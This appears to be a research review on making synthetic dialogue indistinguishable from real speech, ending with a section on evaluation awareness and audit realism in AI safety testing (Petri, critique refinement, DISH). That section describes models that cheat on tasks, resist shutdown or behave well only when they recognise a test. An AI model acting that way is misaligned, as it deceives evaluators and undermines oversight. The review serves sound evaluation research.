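In one finished meeting, the head of engineering opens with "Hey. Failover." and a colleague reports on a technical fault without explaining the terms. The virologist in MIMIC's scene, by contrast, opens with a short lecture on vaccine development, although the other speakers are also experts.

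None of the eight tells is about agreement, and OSynth's loop deals with tidiness more directly than with consensus. Gemini might count Priya's quick concession as part of a clean arc, and Opus's instructions call for unresolved problems and speakers who talk past each other. But a meeting in which everybody agrees could still pass if it wanders and ends vaguely.

The revision loop may also create new cues. Opus follows a checklist that requires every meeting to leave its main topic for at least four turns, contain an abandoned clause, blur somebody's role and end with logistics. Real meetings have some of these features some of the time, so if nearly all of OSynth's meetings have all of them, that regularity is itself a synthetic cue. Gemini can't detect it because it is given only one synthetic meeting at a time.

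The choice of AMI also matters because many of its speakers were playing roles in an invented product-design project, whereas OSynth also covers sales calls, customer support and medicine. A draft that Gemini mistakes for real dialogue has become hard to distinguish from AMI, but it may still not sound like a real sales call.

Porada and colleagues set the limit of five rounds to save time. In test runs that allowed ten, many meetings were still being edited after the fifth. Gemini could therefore probably still identify some of the released meetings as synthetic when they left the loop, although human readers did only somewhat better than chance on excerpts.

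### Judges from the same family

In an early version of OSynth, one Claude model wrote, judged and revised the transcripts. It typically classified a draft as indistinguishable from a real meeting in the first round, which ended the loop, even though the drafts still had tidy recaps, perfect handovers between speakers and no abandoned topics. Gemini consistently flagged such features and accepted drafts only after several rounds of edits.

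A likely explanation is that a model's idea of a normal meeting guides both its writing and its judging. If Claude's idea of a meeting includes a closing recap, it will write one and then not flag it as odd. Studies of other tasks have found that models often favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had models rank medical answers, including their own, and every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the rest of the panel did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges seem to prefer their own kind of answer even when it is unlabelled.

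Judges' preference for their own model family is less consistent. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts by Claude, Gemini and GPT judges. After allowing for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's answers, it found that judges were slightly less likely to reject answers from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma judge preferred Gemma's output 3.8 percentage points more often than the other judges did, and the Llama judge preferred Llama's output 2.6 points more often, but the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's output 2.8 points less often.

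Biases of this size can't explain why Claude approved almost everything in the first round. Gemini may be better at detecting synthetic meetings, whoever wrote them. Porada and colleagues changed both the judge's model and its family, and they give no approval rates for the early version. A clearer test would have Claude and Gemini each judge drafts by both. If each mistook mostly its own drafts for real meetings, the family would be the problem. Until somebody runs that test, using a judge from another family is an easy precaution supported by plausible but thin evidence. MIMIC did not use one, which is another reason to be cautious about its low number of major edits.

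A model that revises its own text without an outside judge also runs out of changes quickly. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, asked GPT-5.5 to improve 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times in a row. At the model's default settings, the share of the text that changed in each round closely followed the formula

share changed ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007,

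where t is 0 for the first revision, 1 for the second, and so on. This gives about 6.6% for the first revision, 3.0% for the second and 1.6% for the third, after which the changes level off near 0.7%. With randomness turned off, every abstract reached a version that GPT-5.5 returned unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average.

Wu and colleagues suggest stopping when the edits become small. That makes sense for abstracts, and a Gemini judge preferred the final version of all ten it compared. For dialogue, the rule could be misleading, because small edits show only that the text is close to the model's default style. If that style is polite and tidy, the loop will settle on polite and tidy meetings. OSynth's judge prevents this by supplying new objections in every round, based on a comparison with real speech.

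### Realistic interruptions or stock ones

MIMIC adds interruptions to make meetings more realistic, including jokes, time checks, misunderstandings that are "quickly resolved" and technical trouble such as "You're on mute". OSynth, by contrast, bans mute jokes, pets, deliveries and scripted forgetfulness because it treats them as signs of a synthetic meeting.

OSynth also criticises interruptions without consequences, such as the phone call in the pandemic scene. The phone rings, the virologist apologises, everybody chuckles and the discussion continues. OSynth requires an interruption to cause the speakers some difficulty. For example, if Tom's connection dropped just as Dana proposed the delay, he might come back and argue about the old date, and the others would have to explain what he had missed.

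Neither paper tests interruptions separately, so it isn't clear which approach produces more realistic meetings. A joke about being muted could fit OSynth, which includes video calls, because people do forget to unmute themselves. It would look out of place next to an excerpt from AMI, whose participants sat together in meeting rooms in the mid-2000s. Models may also use such jokes far more often than people do, though a total ban could be as unrealistic as a joke in every meeting. The best guide would be data on how often real meetings of the same kind are interrupted and what happens next.

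### Losing words

OSynth's loop originally made transcripts shorter in every round. When Gemini flagged a meeting as too efficient, Opus could permanently delete a topic, which can easily create a loose end. Gemini probably couldn't detect that the meeting was shrinking, because it received only as many lines as the AMI excerpt had.

Porada and colleagues solved this with a minimum length based on the meeting's scheduled duration. At 180 words a minute, the average speaking rate in OSynth, ten minutes of talk is about 1,800 words. The loop rejects any revision below the minimum. When a transcript gets close to the minimum, Opus can no longer delete topics and must rearrange the existing ones instead.

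A model can delete a decision and still meet a minimum length by filling the space with small talk. OSynth therefore extracts each meeting's decisions and action items only after the editing is finished, and bases the reference summary on the edited transcript, so the summary should also omit any topic that Opus dropped. MIMIC writes the summary first, and the director checks the scene against it before the final editing. If the editor then removes a point, the summary still contains it, and a note-taking program that correctly leaves it out will lose marks.

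A model asked to make small corrections can end up summarising. In a separate experiment, Porada and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 correct the spelling of technical terms in automatic transcripts and told it not to paraphrase or summarise. The speech recogniser had got more than half of the words wrong. Across 409 turns, Haiku deleted about 25% of the words on average, and 13% of the turns lost more than half of their words. In one turn, a measurement of "one twenty" became "twenty". The same kind of correction did little damage to cleaner transcripts. Haiku apparently treated the garbled words as noise, and an editor might do the same with hesitations and false starts that an earlier step had added on purpose. Hesitations should therefore be added last, as in OSynth.

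Small losses can also add up over repeated rewrites. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), a model rephrased hospital notes five times, each time starting from its previous version. Programs trained on the notes predicted hospital readmission about equally well after each round, but became steadily worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on fine details. An editor who reads only the latest version may miss the lost details because the general story is still intact.

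### Checking that the content survived

A common automatic check compares the overall meaning of two texts, but changing one number hardly affects the result. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that extracts the numbers, dates, names of people and organisations, and quoted phrases from the original text, then checks whether each one is still in the rewrite. It treats different forms of the same number, such as $1.9 billion and $1,900 million, as equal, but quoted phrases must match word for word.

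Eleven commercial humanizers each rewrote the same 33 texts, 20 of which contained at least one item to check. Each tool changed or dropped an item in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts. In an earlier test with other texts, the range was 19% to 50%.

Quoted phrases account for much of this. The texts contained 15 of them, and no tool kept more than four intact. But nine of the 15, including sample lines for asking for a promotion, were not anyone's actual words, so rewording them doesn't make a text false. With quotations excluded, the tools still changed a number or name in 11% to 58% of the texts, and ten of the 11 tools did so in at least 20%.

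These errors are not an inevitable result of evading detection. Tools whose output commercial detectors more often classified as human tended to preserve fewer items, but the correlation was weak and uncertain (−0.46, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.08). The two tools whose output was least often classified as human still changed items in 55% and 45% of the texts, while one of the tools best at evading detection changed items in only 35%. Eleven tools and 20 texts are too few to rule out a trade-off, but the results don't justify accepting changed facts.

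The open humanizer from the earlier detector test kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in the federal passages. But it reworded 67% to 78% of the quoted phrases, most of which were real statements by named people, even though its prompt required it to keep every quotation unchanged. Rewritten text therefore needs to be checked even when the prompt includes an instruction to preserve the content.

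The program also misses some changes. One rewrite changed the advice to rest "2–3 days before the event" to taking it easy the day before, and the program missed this because the number 2 also appeared elsewhere in the text. It also ignores the loss of words such as "nearly", which can change a sentence's meaning. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an editor who changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent", which makes the sentence false if the true value is 1.49%. Similarly, changing Tom's "we might finish by Friday" in a meeting to "we'll finish by Friday" would turn a guess into a promise. The program also raises some false alarms. In two checks by AI systems, 84% and 100% of the changes it flagged were real.

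A loop can run such checks in every round. In *EMSDialog*, Ge, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) turned ambulance reports into 4,414 conversations between medics, patients and bystanders. A program extracts medical terms from the report and the conversation, matches them by exact wording or similar meaning, and lists any that the model has left out or invented. The model must correct its plan and first draft until no such errors remain. A refining step then makes the dialogue more natural, so a medic who had declared a patient "oriented to place" might instead ask, "Where are we?" The same program and a language model that criticises the style check the refined version for up to five rounds.

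Ge and colleagues also check that topics follow each other in an order based on official guidelines. This suits ambulance crews, who follow a protocol. In an office meeting, the same rule would forbid the detours that OSynth is meant to add, so a content check has to allow the changes the editor is supposed to make.

Before editing Dana's meeting, a builder could list what must stay the same: the launch moves by two weeks, Tom gets more time for testing, and Priya will tell the customers today. Each item should include the speaker, because giving Priya's promise to Tom is an error even if the wording doesn't change. Priya's instant agreement is not on the list, so the editor can let her complain first. If her complaint leads the group to keep the old date, the check will flag the changed decision, and the builder can reject the revision or write a new summary. The builder should check every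 round against the original list rather than the previous draft, so that small losses don't build up unnoticed.

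## Testing whether readers can still spot the revised dialogue

A revised meeting transcript can keep every decision and still sound synthetic. The simplest check is to ask judges who had no part in the revision to tell it from a real one. In several recent tests, readers of good synthetic dialogue were right only about 50% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. How much such a score means depends on how the researchers posed the question, how much text the readers saw and how many judgements they made.

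### One transcript or two

In a single-transcript test, a judge reads one conversation and decides whether it is real or synthetic. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, the judge sees one real and one synthetic conversation and must pick the synthetic one.

When judges see one transcript at a time, their accuracy depends partly on how willing they are to say "synthetic". For example, a judge who says it for 20% of synthetic transcripts and 5% of real ones is right 57.5% of the time on equal numbers of both. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the judge flags synthetic transcripts four times as often as real ones. Showing the judge one transcript of each kind and asking which is synthetic removes most of this problem, because the judge no longer has to decide whether a transcript seems synthetic enough to flag.

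If a judge in the forced-choice test privately scores both texts and picks the one that seems more synthetic, the share of correct choices equals the AUROC of those scores. An AUROC of 0.8, for example, means the judge chooses correctly in 80% of pairs.

Forced choice works well for testing whether two kinds of text differ at all. It is a poorer guide to how readers do in practice, where a teacher or customer-service agent sees one text without a real one to compare it with. A single-transcript test is closer to that situation, as long as it includes real transcripts and the researchers report errors on real and generated transcripts separately.

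### OSynth's readers

Porada and colleagues tested OSynth's revised meetings with a forced-choice task. The raters worked professionally with meeting transcripts. After three practice trials with feedback, they saw pairs of 150- to 300-word excerpts with the speakers' names removed. The real excerpts came from two collections of recorded meetings, AMI and NOTSOFAR-1. The instructions warned raters not to decide from technical terms or project names alone, and the analysis included only the 24 raters who passed both attention checks.

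Raters picked the synthetic excerpt in 213 of 378 trials, or 56.3%, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 61%, so the result is above chance (p = 0.016). A rater who recognised one in eight synthetic excerpts and guessed at random on the rest would be expected to get this score.

That calculation treats the 378 trials as independent, which is why Porada and colleagues call their test "naive". Each rater made about 16 judgements, and some raters are probably better than others. If two judgements by the same rater had a correlation of only 0.05, the interval would widen to about 50% to 63%. Raters could then have been unable to tell the difference at all, or they could have been better at it than 56.3% suggests.

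On a set of control transcripts, the same raters were right in 43 of 54 trials (79.6%), which shows that they were paying attention and could catch a more obvious fake. Some of the gap of 23 percentage points may come from a better drafting model rather than the revision loop, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted OSynth's meetings, whereas the control transcripts came from Claude Haiku, a smaller model. A fair control would have been Sonnet's drafts from before the revision.

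Raters also saw only 5% to 10% of an average OSynth meeting, which has about 2,900 words. An excerpt that short can reveal stiff wording, but not that Priya never objects to anything or that the group settles every topic by the end. When raters chose correctly, they often mentioned over-articulated agendas, almost no overlapping speech and unusually clean changes of topic. Overlapping speech isn't among the eight tells that Gemini checked for, so the loop was unlikely to add it.

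Porada and colleagues also tested whole meetings, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. It classified 50 real AMI meetings and 50 OSynth meetings, one at a time, with 59% accuracy, and labelled 91 of the 100 as real. The researchers conclude that the judge leans strongly towards "real", and that the result fits their finding that OSynth excerpts lack obvious signs of being synthetic.

GPT-5.4 correctly identified nine of the synthetic meetings (18%) and mislabelled none of the 50 real ones, which would be very unlikely if it were guessing (p ≈ 0.003). If the sample is representative, a detector this cautious could pick out about 380 of OSynth's 2,126 meetings. With so few real meetings in the test, however, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. Porada and colleagues also say that modern models in general may have seen AMI during training. If GPT-5.4 did, it might raise more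 false alarms on real meetings it had never seen.

### When readers do no better than chance

A result near 50% is easy to misread because a small test can miss a real difference. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) built simulated users that work with an AI agent over many turns. Annotators read 64 transcripts without knowing their source, 16 from each of four groups: real users, the full system, a version without parts of the prompt describing the user's character, and a version that started from an invented persona instead of a real request. The researchers matched the number of turns and standardised the formatting.

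Annotators judged the real users to be human in 75% of cases, the full system's simulated users in 72%, and those of the two weaker versions in 66% and 62%. Lv and colleagues report that annotators were right 51.6% of the time (p = 0.90) and conclude that the annotators could not reliably distinguish the simulated users from real ones. These figures fit 33 correct answers out of 64, from two annotators who each judged the 16 real and 16 full-system transcripts.

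With 64 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 63%. This rules out that the simulated users were obvious fakes, but not a difference as large as the one in OSynth. Single transcripts are also harder to judge than pairs. Under the standard statistical model, raters who are right on 56.3% of pairs would be right on only about 54.5% of single transcripts. A test with 64 answers would detect an effect that small less than one time in ten.

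The study also had no group of transcripts that annotators reliably identified as machine-generated. Even the weakest version passed as human in 62% of cases, and the full system's lead over the two weaker versions was two or three answers out of 32. The annotators agreed no more often than expected by chance. Lv and colleagues take this to mean that the transcripts contained no shared signal, but two annotators who were bad at the task would produce the same result.

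*TRACER* (2026) reports a more convincing test of another user simulator. In each of 500 sessions, annotators saw a real and a simulated dialogue for the same user profile and tried to pick the human one. They were right in over 98% of cases when the simulator was a general-purpose language model, which shows that they knew what to look for. Their accuracy fell to 61.8% when the simulator was a fine-tuned model and 49.5% when it had gone through TRACER's full training. With 500 independent judgements, the last figure has a confidence interval of about 45% to 54%.

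Even a large test is weak evidence if the texts are very short. *IP-Dialog* (2025) reports that annotators who judged 100 real and 100 synthetic dialogues were right 52.2% of the time, and takes this as a sign that the two are nearly indistinguishable. But the dialogues averaged about 29 tokens, or perhaps two short sentences. That is too short to show cues such as speakers agreeing too quickly or resolving every issue.

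Models can be better at detecting simulated dialogue in longer texts. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), GPT-6 Luna tried to tell real users of a coding agent from simulated ones, using either single replies or whole sessions. For one version of the simulator, the "Turing distance" (the number of percentage points between the judge's accuracy and 50%) was 19.3 on single replies and 24.7 on whole sessions. Accuracies of 30% and 70% give the same distance, because a judge that consistently mistakes the simulated user for the real one has still detected a difference.

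### The Collective Turing Test

More text doesn't always help people spot machine-written dialogue. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real Reddit posts and comments from December 2023 and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite the group discussions from scratch. Each new comment replied to the same person as the original and had about the same number of words. Participants saw the two versions side by side, under the same invented usernames, and chose the human one. The final data contain 1,205 judgements by 203 participants, on discussions with 1 to 16 comments.

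Participants chose correctly 61% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing with this many judgements. Bouleimen and colleagues count the 39% error rate as a pass because it exceeds the 30% often associated with Alan Turing's original test. That standard is too generous for a forced choice, where guessing produces a 50% error rate.

Participants were right 66% of the time against GPT-4o but only 56% against Llama 3. The researchers suggest that Llama 3 may have learned from more social media text and that OpenAI had polished GPT-4o more heavily as a commercial assistant. Their statistical model allowed for differences in skill between participants, so it did not treat repeated answers from one person as if they came from different people. This makes their comparison of the language models more trustworthy.

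Bouleimen and colleagues expected longer discussions to be easier to judge, but found no steady trend. Participants did significantly better with eight comments than with one, but not with 16. They may have become tired or stopped reading carefully, so a test on whole meetings needs a way to make sure people read them.

After the test, participants described how they had spotted the AI discussions. The researchers classified the answers of the 58 people who had been right at least 80% of the time:

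| Cue | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Formal, polished or robotic wording | 49.1% |
| Few typos or little slang | 21.1% |
| Lack of personality, too much agreement | 19.3% |
| Too much explanation | 15.8% |
| Politeness | 14.0% |
| Repetitive language | 14.0% |
| Length of the comments | 14.0% |

The prompt had told the models to include typos and to avoid reassuring people or explicitly expressing agreement. Participants still complained about missing typos and excessive agreement. The instructions may have worked only partly, or participants may have named faults they expected an AI to have. The complaints about length point to the second explanation, because the researchers had matched the word counts. However, Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models said less in the same number of words.

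The 58 participants may not have been especially skilled either. If everybody had a 61% chance of being right on each of six pairs, about 50 of the 203 would get five or six right, so most of the 58 could have been lucky. Their answers are useful suggestions for an editor to test, but weak evidence of what makes synthetic discussions recognizable.

### Plausible one at a time

Suppose a builder has ten real meetings with 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 objections. The average is two, so the builder tells the editing model to put two objections into every synthetic meeting. Each synthetic meeting looks plausible, because real meetings with two objections exist. But in a set of ten, there is no meeting where everyone agrees from the start or where a heated argument breaks out.

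The synthetic meetings would pass the test with human readers and still be easy for a program to detect. Shown a real meeting and a synthetic one, a reader who takes a lack of conflict as a sign of a machine would identify the synthetic one only 35% of the time, because most of the real meetings have fewer than two objections. A program that had learned from many examples that synthetic meetings always have exactly two objections would be right 95% of the time.

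In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), people rated technical-support conversations from a Qwen-based simulator as about as realistic and coherent as real ones, yet trained classifiers separated the two with very high accuracy. The paper suggests that synthetic conversations can seem plausible individually without being representative as a whole. It also discusses whether the classifiers relied on irrelevant features, such as small incoherences that replacing names may have introduced into the real conversations.

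A classifier's accuracy doesn't tell the builder what to fix. For that, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* offers realsim, a framework that compares whole sets of dialogues on eight dimensions:

- what users are trying to do at each step (intent)
- how they react to the chatbot's answers (feedback)
- the emotions they express
- what they reveal about themselves (identity)
- what they seem to know
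- how much they write
- how readable and varied their language is
- how many errors they make

The researchers selected about 1,000 real chatbot dialogues in 16 domains, such as travel planning and mental health. They extracted the user's task from each and gave it to seven simulators, which talked to GPT-4o-mini. A language model labelled intent, feedback, identity and knowledge, while simpler programs measured the rest.

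For counts such as turns or errors, realsim uses the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the values in one set must change to match the other set. In the example with objections, both sets average two, but the distance is also two: four meetings must change by 2, two by 1, one by 0, and the last three by 1, 3 and 6, which makes 20 changes over ten meetings. These are some of the results for realsim's simulated users. A "generic" persona is just "a human user", while an "informed" one fits the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes:

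| User | Average turns | Distance | Average errors | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.01 | – | 9.17 | – |
| UserLM | 7.43 | 1.52 | 10.77 | 1.87 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.01 | 0.91 | 2.06 | 7.11 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.03 | 1.98 | 9.91 | 4.02 |
| GPT-5.2, informed | 7.01 | 1.23 | 6.52 | 3.05 |

GPT-4o-mini matched the human average for number of turns exactly, but not the distribution. GPT-5.2's average for errors was close to the human average with the generic persona and further off with the informed persona. However, its distribution of errors was closer to the human one with the informed persona, so a builder who checked only averages would have chosen the wrong persona.

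For categories such as feedback, realsim uses the total variation distance, which is the share of labels that would have to change for the two sets to match. The distance for feedback was 45.4% for GPT-4o-mini with the generic persona, which praised the chatbot far more often than real users did, and 6.7% for UserLM, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages. UserLM had an advantage because some of the real dialogues came from the collection it was trained on. It did not reproduce real users' tendency to express sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names.

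Adding detail to the persona sometimes made simulated users less like real ones. The informed persona raised GPT-5.2's distance on identity from 58.0 to 91.5, and its simulated users wrote 2,102 words per dialogue, compared with 150 for real users. Someone reading a few of these dialogues might still have found the personal details convincing. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes how a simulator can miss the human distribution by adding behaviour that real users rarely show or omitting behaviour that they do show. A reader may notice added behaviour in a single dialogue, but omissions are visible only across many.

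Some of realsim's gaps may come from the set-up. The real users had talked to other, mostly older chatbots, so the simulated users may have given more praise partly because they received better answers. The researchers also made every simulated dialogue last at least four turns and stopped it after ten, which affects the length comparison.

A builder needs to run a blind test as well as check how well individual features match. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Claude Opus 5 imitated users' writing style better than a 9-billion-parameter model trained as a simulator (3.92 against 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5), but the judge found the smaller model harder to distinguish from people.

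### A test protocol

Before starting, the builder of a corpus like OSynth should decide what the test is meant to show and how many judgements that requires. These numbers give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in a forced choice, assuming independent judgements:

| Claim | If the truth is | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Readers do better than chance | 60% correct | about 195 |
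| Readers do better than chance | 56% correct | about 545 |
| Readers are right less than 55% of the time | 50% correct | about 615 |
| Revision makes the text harder to spot | a fall from 70% to 60% | about 355 per version |

These numbers rise when each person judges more than one pair. If each rater judges 20 pairs and the correlation within raters is 0.05, the builder needs almost twice as many judgements, or about 60 raters for the third claim. It is therefore more efficient to recruit more people and have each judge fewer pairs. The builder should also fix the number in advance, because someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will often find an effect that isn't there.

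The test needs two versions of each synthetic meeting, the draft and the revision, both from the same writing model. The builder pairs each version with a real meeting of the same kind, and no rater should see both versions of one meeting. A few obvious fakes show whether the raters are paying attention. If raters spot 70% of the drafts and 60% of the revisions, the builder can attribute the 10-point drop to the revision, which was not possible with OSynth's control.

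The real and synthetic texts should have the same length, speaker labels and transcription style. Some pairs should contain whole meetings, or at least the last several minutes. The real meetings should not include any that the editing model used as examples, and ideally they should be unpublished, so that a model judge can't recognise them from its training.

The judges should have had no part in the revision loop. Human raters should not have helped to write the prompts, and should preferably include some people who use language models often, since Russell and colleagues found that such readers were much better at spotting machine text. Model judges should come from a family that did not write, edit or criticise the meetings. The order of the transcripts within each pair should vary, as it does for the realism win rate in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment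 Scaffolds*, because a judge may favour whichever comes first.

A model judge also needs testing. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) tried ten prompts for a small Qwen judge, and the best one picked the real conversation only 71% of the time. If such a judge can't tell revised meetings from real ones, it may simply be weak. The builder should first run the judge on unrevised drafts and report that accuracy alongside the result for the revised meetings.

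The builder can then analyse the answers with a model that allows for differences between raters and between meetings, and report the accuracy for both versions with confidence intervals. Separately comparing the whole sets on features such as objections, dropped topics and length can reveal uniformity that raters don't see when they judge pairs. The raters' reasons will probably suggest further edits. Once the editor has used those reasons, the raters are no longer independent, so the next version needs new raters and new real meetings.

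## Making simulated safety tests read like real use

A model may behave differently if it notices synthetic cues in a safety test. Safety researchers have therefore built their own kind of detector-revision loop, in which a copy of the tested model criticises the test as another model writes it. The loop makes tests harder to recognise, but the strongest models can still identify most of them, and the rewritten tests sometimes no longer measure what they were meant to.

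### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Suppose a coding agent cheats on 10% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests and never cheats when it recognises one. Testers would see it cheat in only 1% of tests. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, since a model may misbehave because nothing in a simulation has consequences.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models distinguish tests from real use, with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Twelve models answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the output served a real purpose or only measured performance. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers did best. The scores depend partly on the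 sample, because every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's real sessions more lifelike than those of other models. Relying on the scores also means assuming that models answer such questions honestly, which nobody has tested.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between evaluation and deployment in all six open-weight models it examined. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models which voice a suspicion of being tested behave much as they otherwise would. The damage to current results may therefore be modest, but a tester can't rule it out from good results, since a model that behaves well only in tests produces the same test transcripts as one that always behaves well. The same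 paper mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### How a Petri audit works

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic first developed, automates such tests. Each audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that a language model, called the auditor, then tests another model, called the target. In one seed, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode and tries to get the target to support destructive plans. From that one paragraph, the auditor invents the user, writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and conducts the conversation. If the target tries to read a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result. A judge model then scores the transcript for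 misbehaviour and for remarks showing that the target suspected a test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of cues that can make a target model suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven cues, such as implausible users and inconsistent tool results, are mistakes that an auditor can correct. Task-driven cues, such as unusual authority or access to secrets, are part of the scenario itself, so removing them may also remove what the test is meant to measure.

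Petri 2.0 added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite of implausible ones before the target model sees them. On Claude models, the filter reduced voiced suspicion by a median of 37.2%, manual improvements to the seeds reduced it by 21.7%, and the two together reduced it by 47.3%. However, several targets took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. From the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was likely because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among routine material, and some targets missed them.

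### Realism win rate

Counting the target model's remarks about being tested misses any suspicion it doesn't state. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses a forced choice like the one for human readers. A judge model sees one audit and one real transcript and ranks them by realism. The realism win rate is the judge's error rate, the share of pairs in which it ranks the audit as more realistic. A rate of 0% means the judge catches every audit, and 50% is expected if it can't tell them apart.

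The main experiment tested whether the target would cheat. The auditor asked it to fix a bug without changing the tests, but no fix could pass one of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, these audits had a win rate of 4.6% against real coding sessions. The win rate rose to 32.8% when the researchers let the auditor copy from a collection of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In its reasoning, the judge described the audits as "too clean" much less often, but it mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor has more to keep track of in a richer environment.

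Real material helped less when a test seemed artificial for other reasons. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the collection. A more detailed and plausible seed raised it to 15.0%, and the collection then added only 4.3 points. In chat audits for flattery, examples of real users' messages hardly made the auditor's own messages more convincing.

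For some scenarios, 50% may be the wrong goal. When Sonnet 4.5 compared real conversations with each other, it tended to mistake the ones with harmful requests for tests. An audit about a harmful request could therefore look exactly like a real conversation of that kind and still lose most comparisons with everyday coding sessions. A fair comparison needs real conversations about similar requests, which are hard to obtain.

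### Critique refinement

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues used copies of the target as both critic and selector, because the target's own idea of realism is the one that matters. Their method, critique refinement, works on every action by the auditor, whether it is a system prompt, a user's message or a tool result:

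1. The auditor writes a candidate action.
2. A copy of the target reads the seed, the conversation so far and the candidate, and writes a critique explaining how to make the candidate look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites the candidate.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and picks the one that seems to come from real use. The winner goes into the next round of criticism.
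5. Four of these chains run in parallel, with two rounds each, and their winners meet in a knockout tournament.
6. The overall winner enters the conversation, and the program deletes the drafts and critiques from the auditor's context.

Each action therefore takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons. This loop must finish each action before the target replies, whereas the loops for synthetic meetings edit completed text.

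Criticism helps more than extra drafts because it can identify particular flaws, while each extra draft is only another sample from the same auditor. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, 16 rounds of criticism in a single chain raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight uncriticised drafts barely changed it.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tested the version with four chains on 149 seeds. The target also served as the judge and compared each audit with 20 real chats and 20 real coding sessions. The costs are estimates from a subset of 50 seeds:

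| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, refined audit | Share of the gap to 50% closed | Cost relative to an ordinary audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 40% | 21 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 25% | 29 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 10% | 23 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 10% | 18 times |

The gains are large in relative terms, but Sonnet 4.6 still identified the audit in 74% of comparisons, Opus 4.8 in 93%, and GPT-5.5 in 94%. The researchers estimate that, with software that reuses repeated text efficiently, a refined audit of Sonnet 4.6 should cost about $19 and an ordinary one $0.93. Their own program did not reuse text this way, and the refined audit actually cost them about $38.

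Each target judged its own audits, and some models are better judges than others, so comparing the rows does not reveal which target had the most realistic audits. In a variant of the experiment with a different auditor and selection rule, the small model Haiku 4.5 ranked ordinary audits as more realistic than real transcripts 66% of the time, and refined audits 83% of the time. Because 83% is further from the 50% expected by chance, the refined audits were, if anything, easier for Haiku to tell apart from real use, although it usually mistook them for the real transcripts.

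The same variant shows why testers shouldn't rely on what targets say. For Opus 4.7, the average score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%. When asked to choose, the model still picked out the audit in 89% of comparisons.

Optimising an audit against one model's judgments could produce text that only that model rates as realistic. To check, Ahlqvist and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's coding audits. Critique refinement still raised the win rate, though the size of the gain varied with the judge. A deceptive target could also give its auditor bad advice or pretend to be fooled. The researchers saw no sign of this, but they did not investigate it.

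### Cues outside the conversation

Some cues are in the software around the conversation, so better messages can't remove them. A coding agent normally runs inside a harness, a program such as Claude Code that supplies the system prompt, defines the tools and inserts reminders. In an ordinary audit, the auditor has to imitate the harness. DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), the other technique from Ahlqvist and colleagues, runs the target inside the real program and intercepts the traffic between them, so the auditor can still simulate the user and the tool results. Anthropic describes it as an add-on to the third version of Petri.

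On 24 coding seeds, half of them rephrasings of the other half, the harness alone raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The other three targets gained one or two points, which may be due to chance. Adding four rounds of critique to the harness gave the highest win rate on every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5. The two techniques therefore seem to remove different cues.

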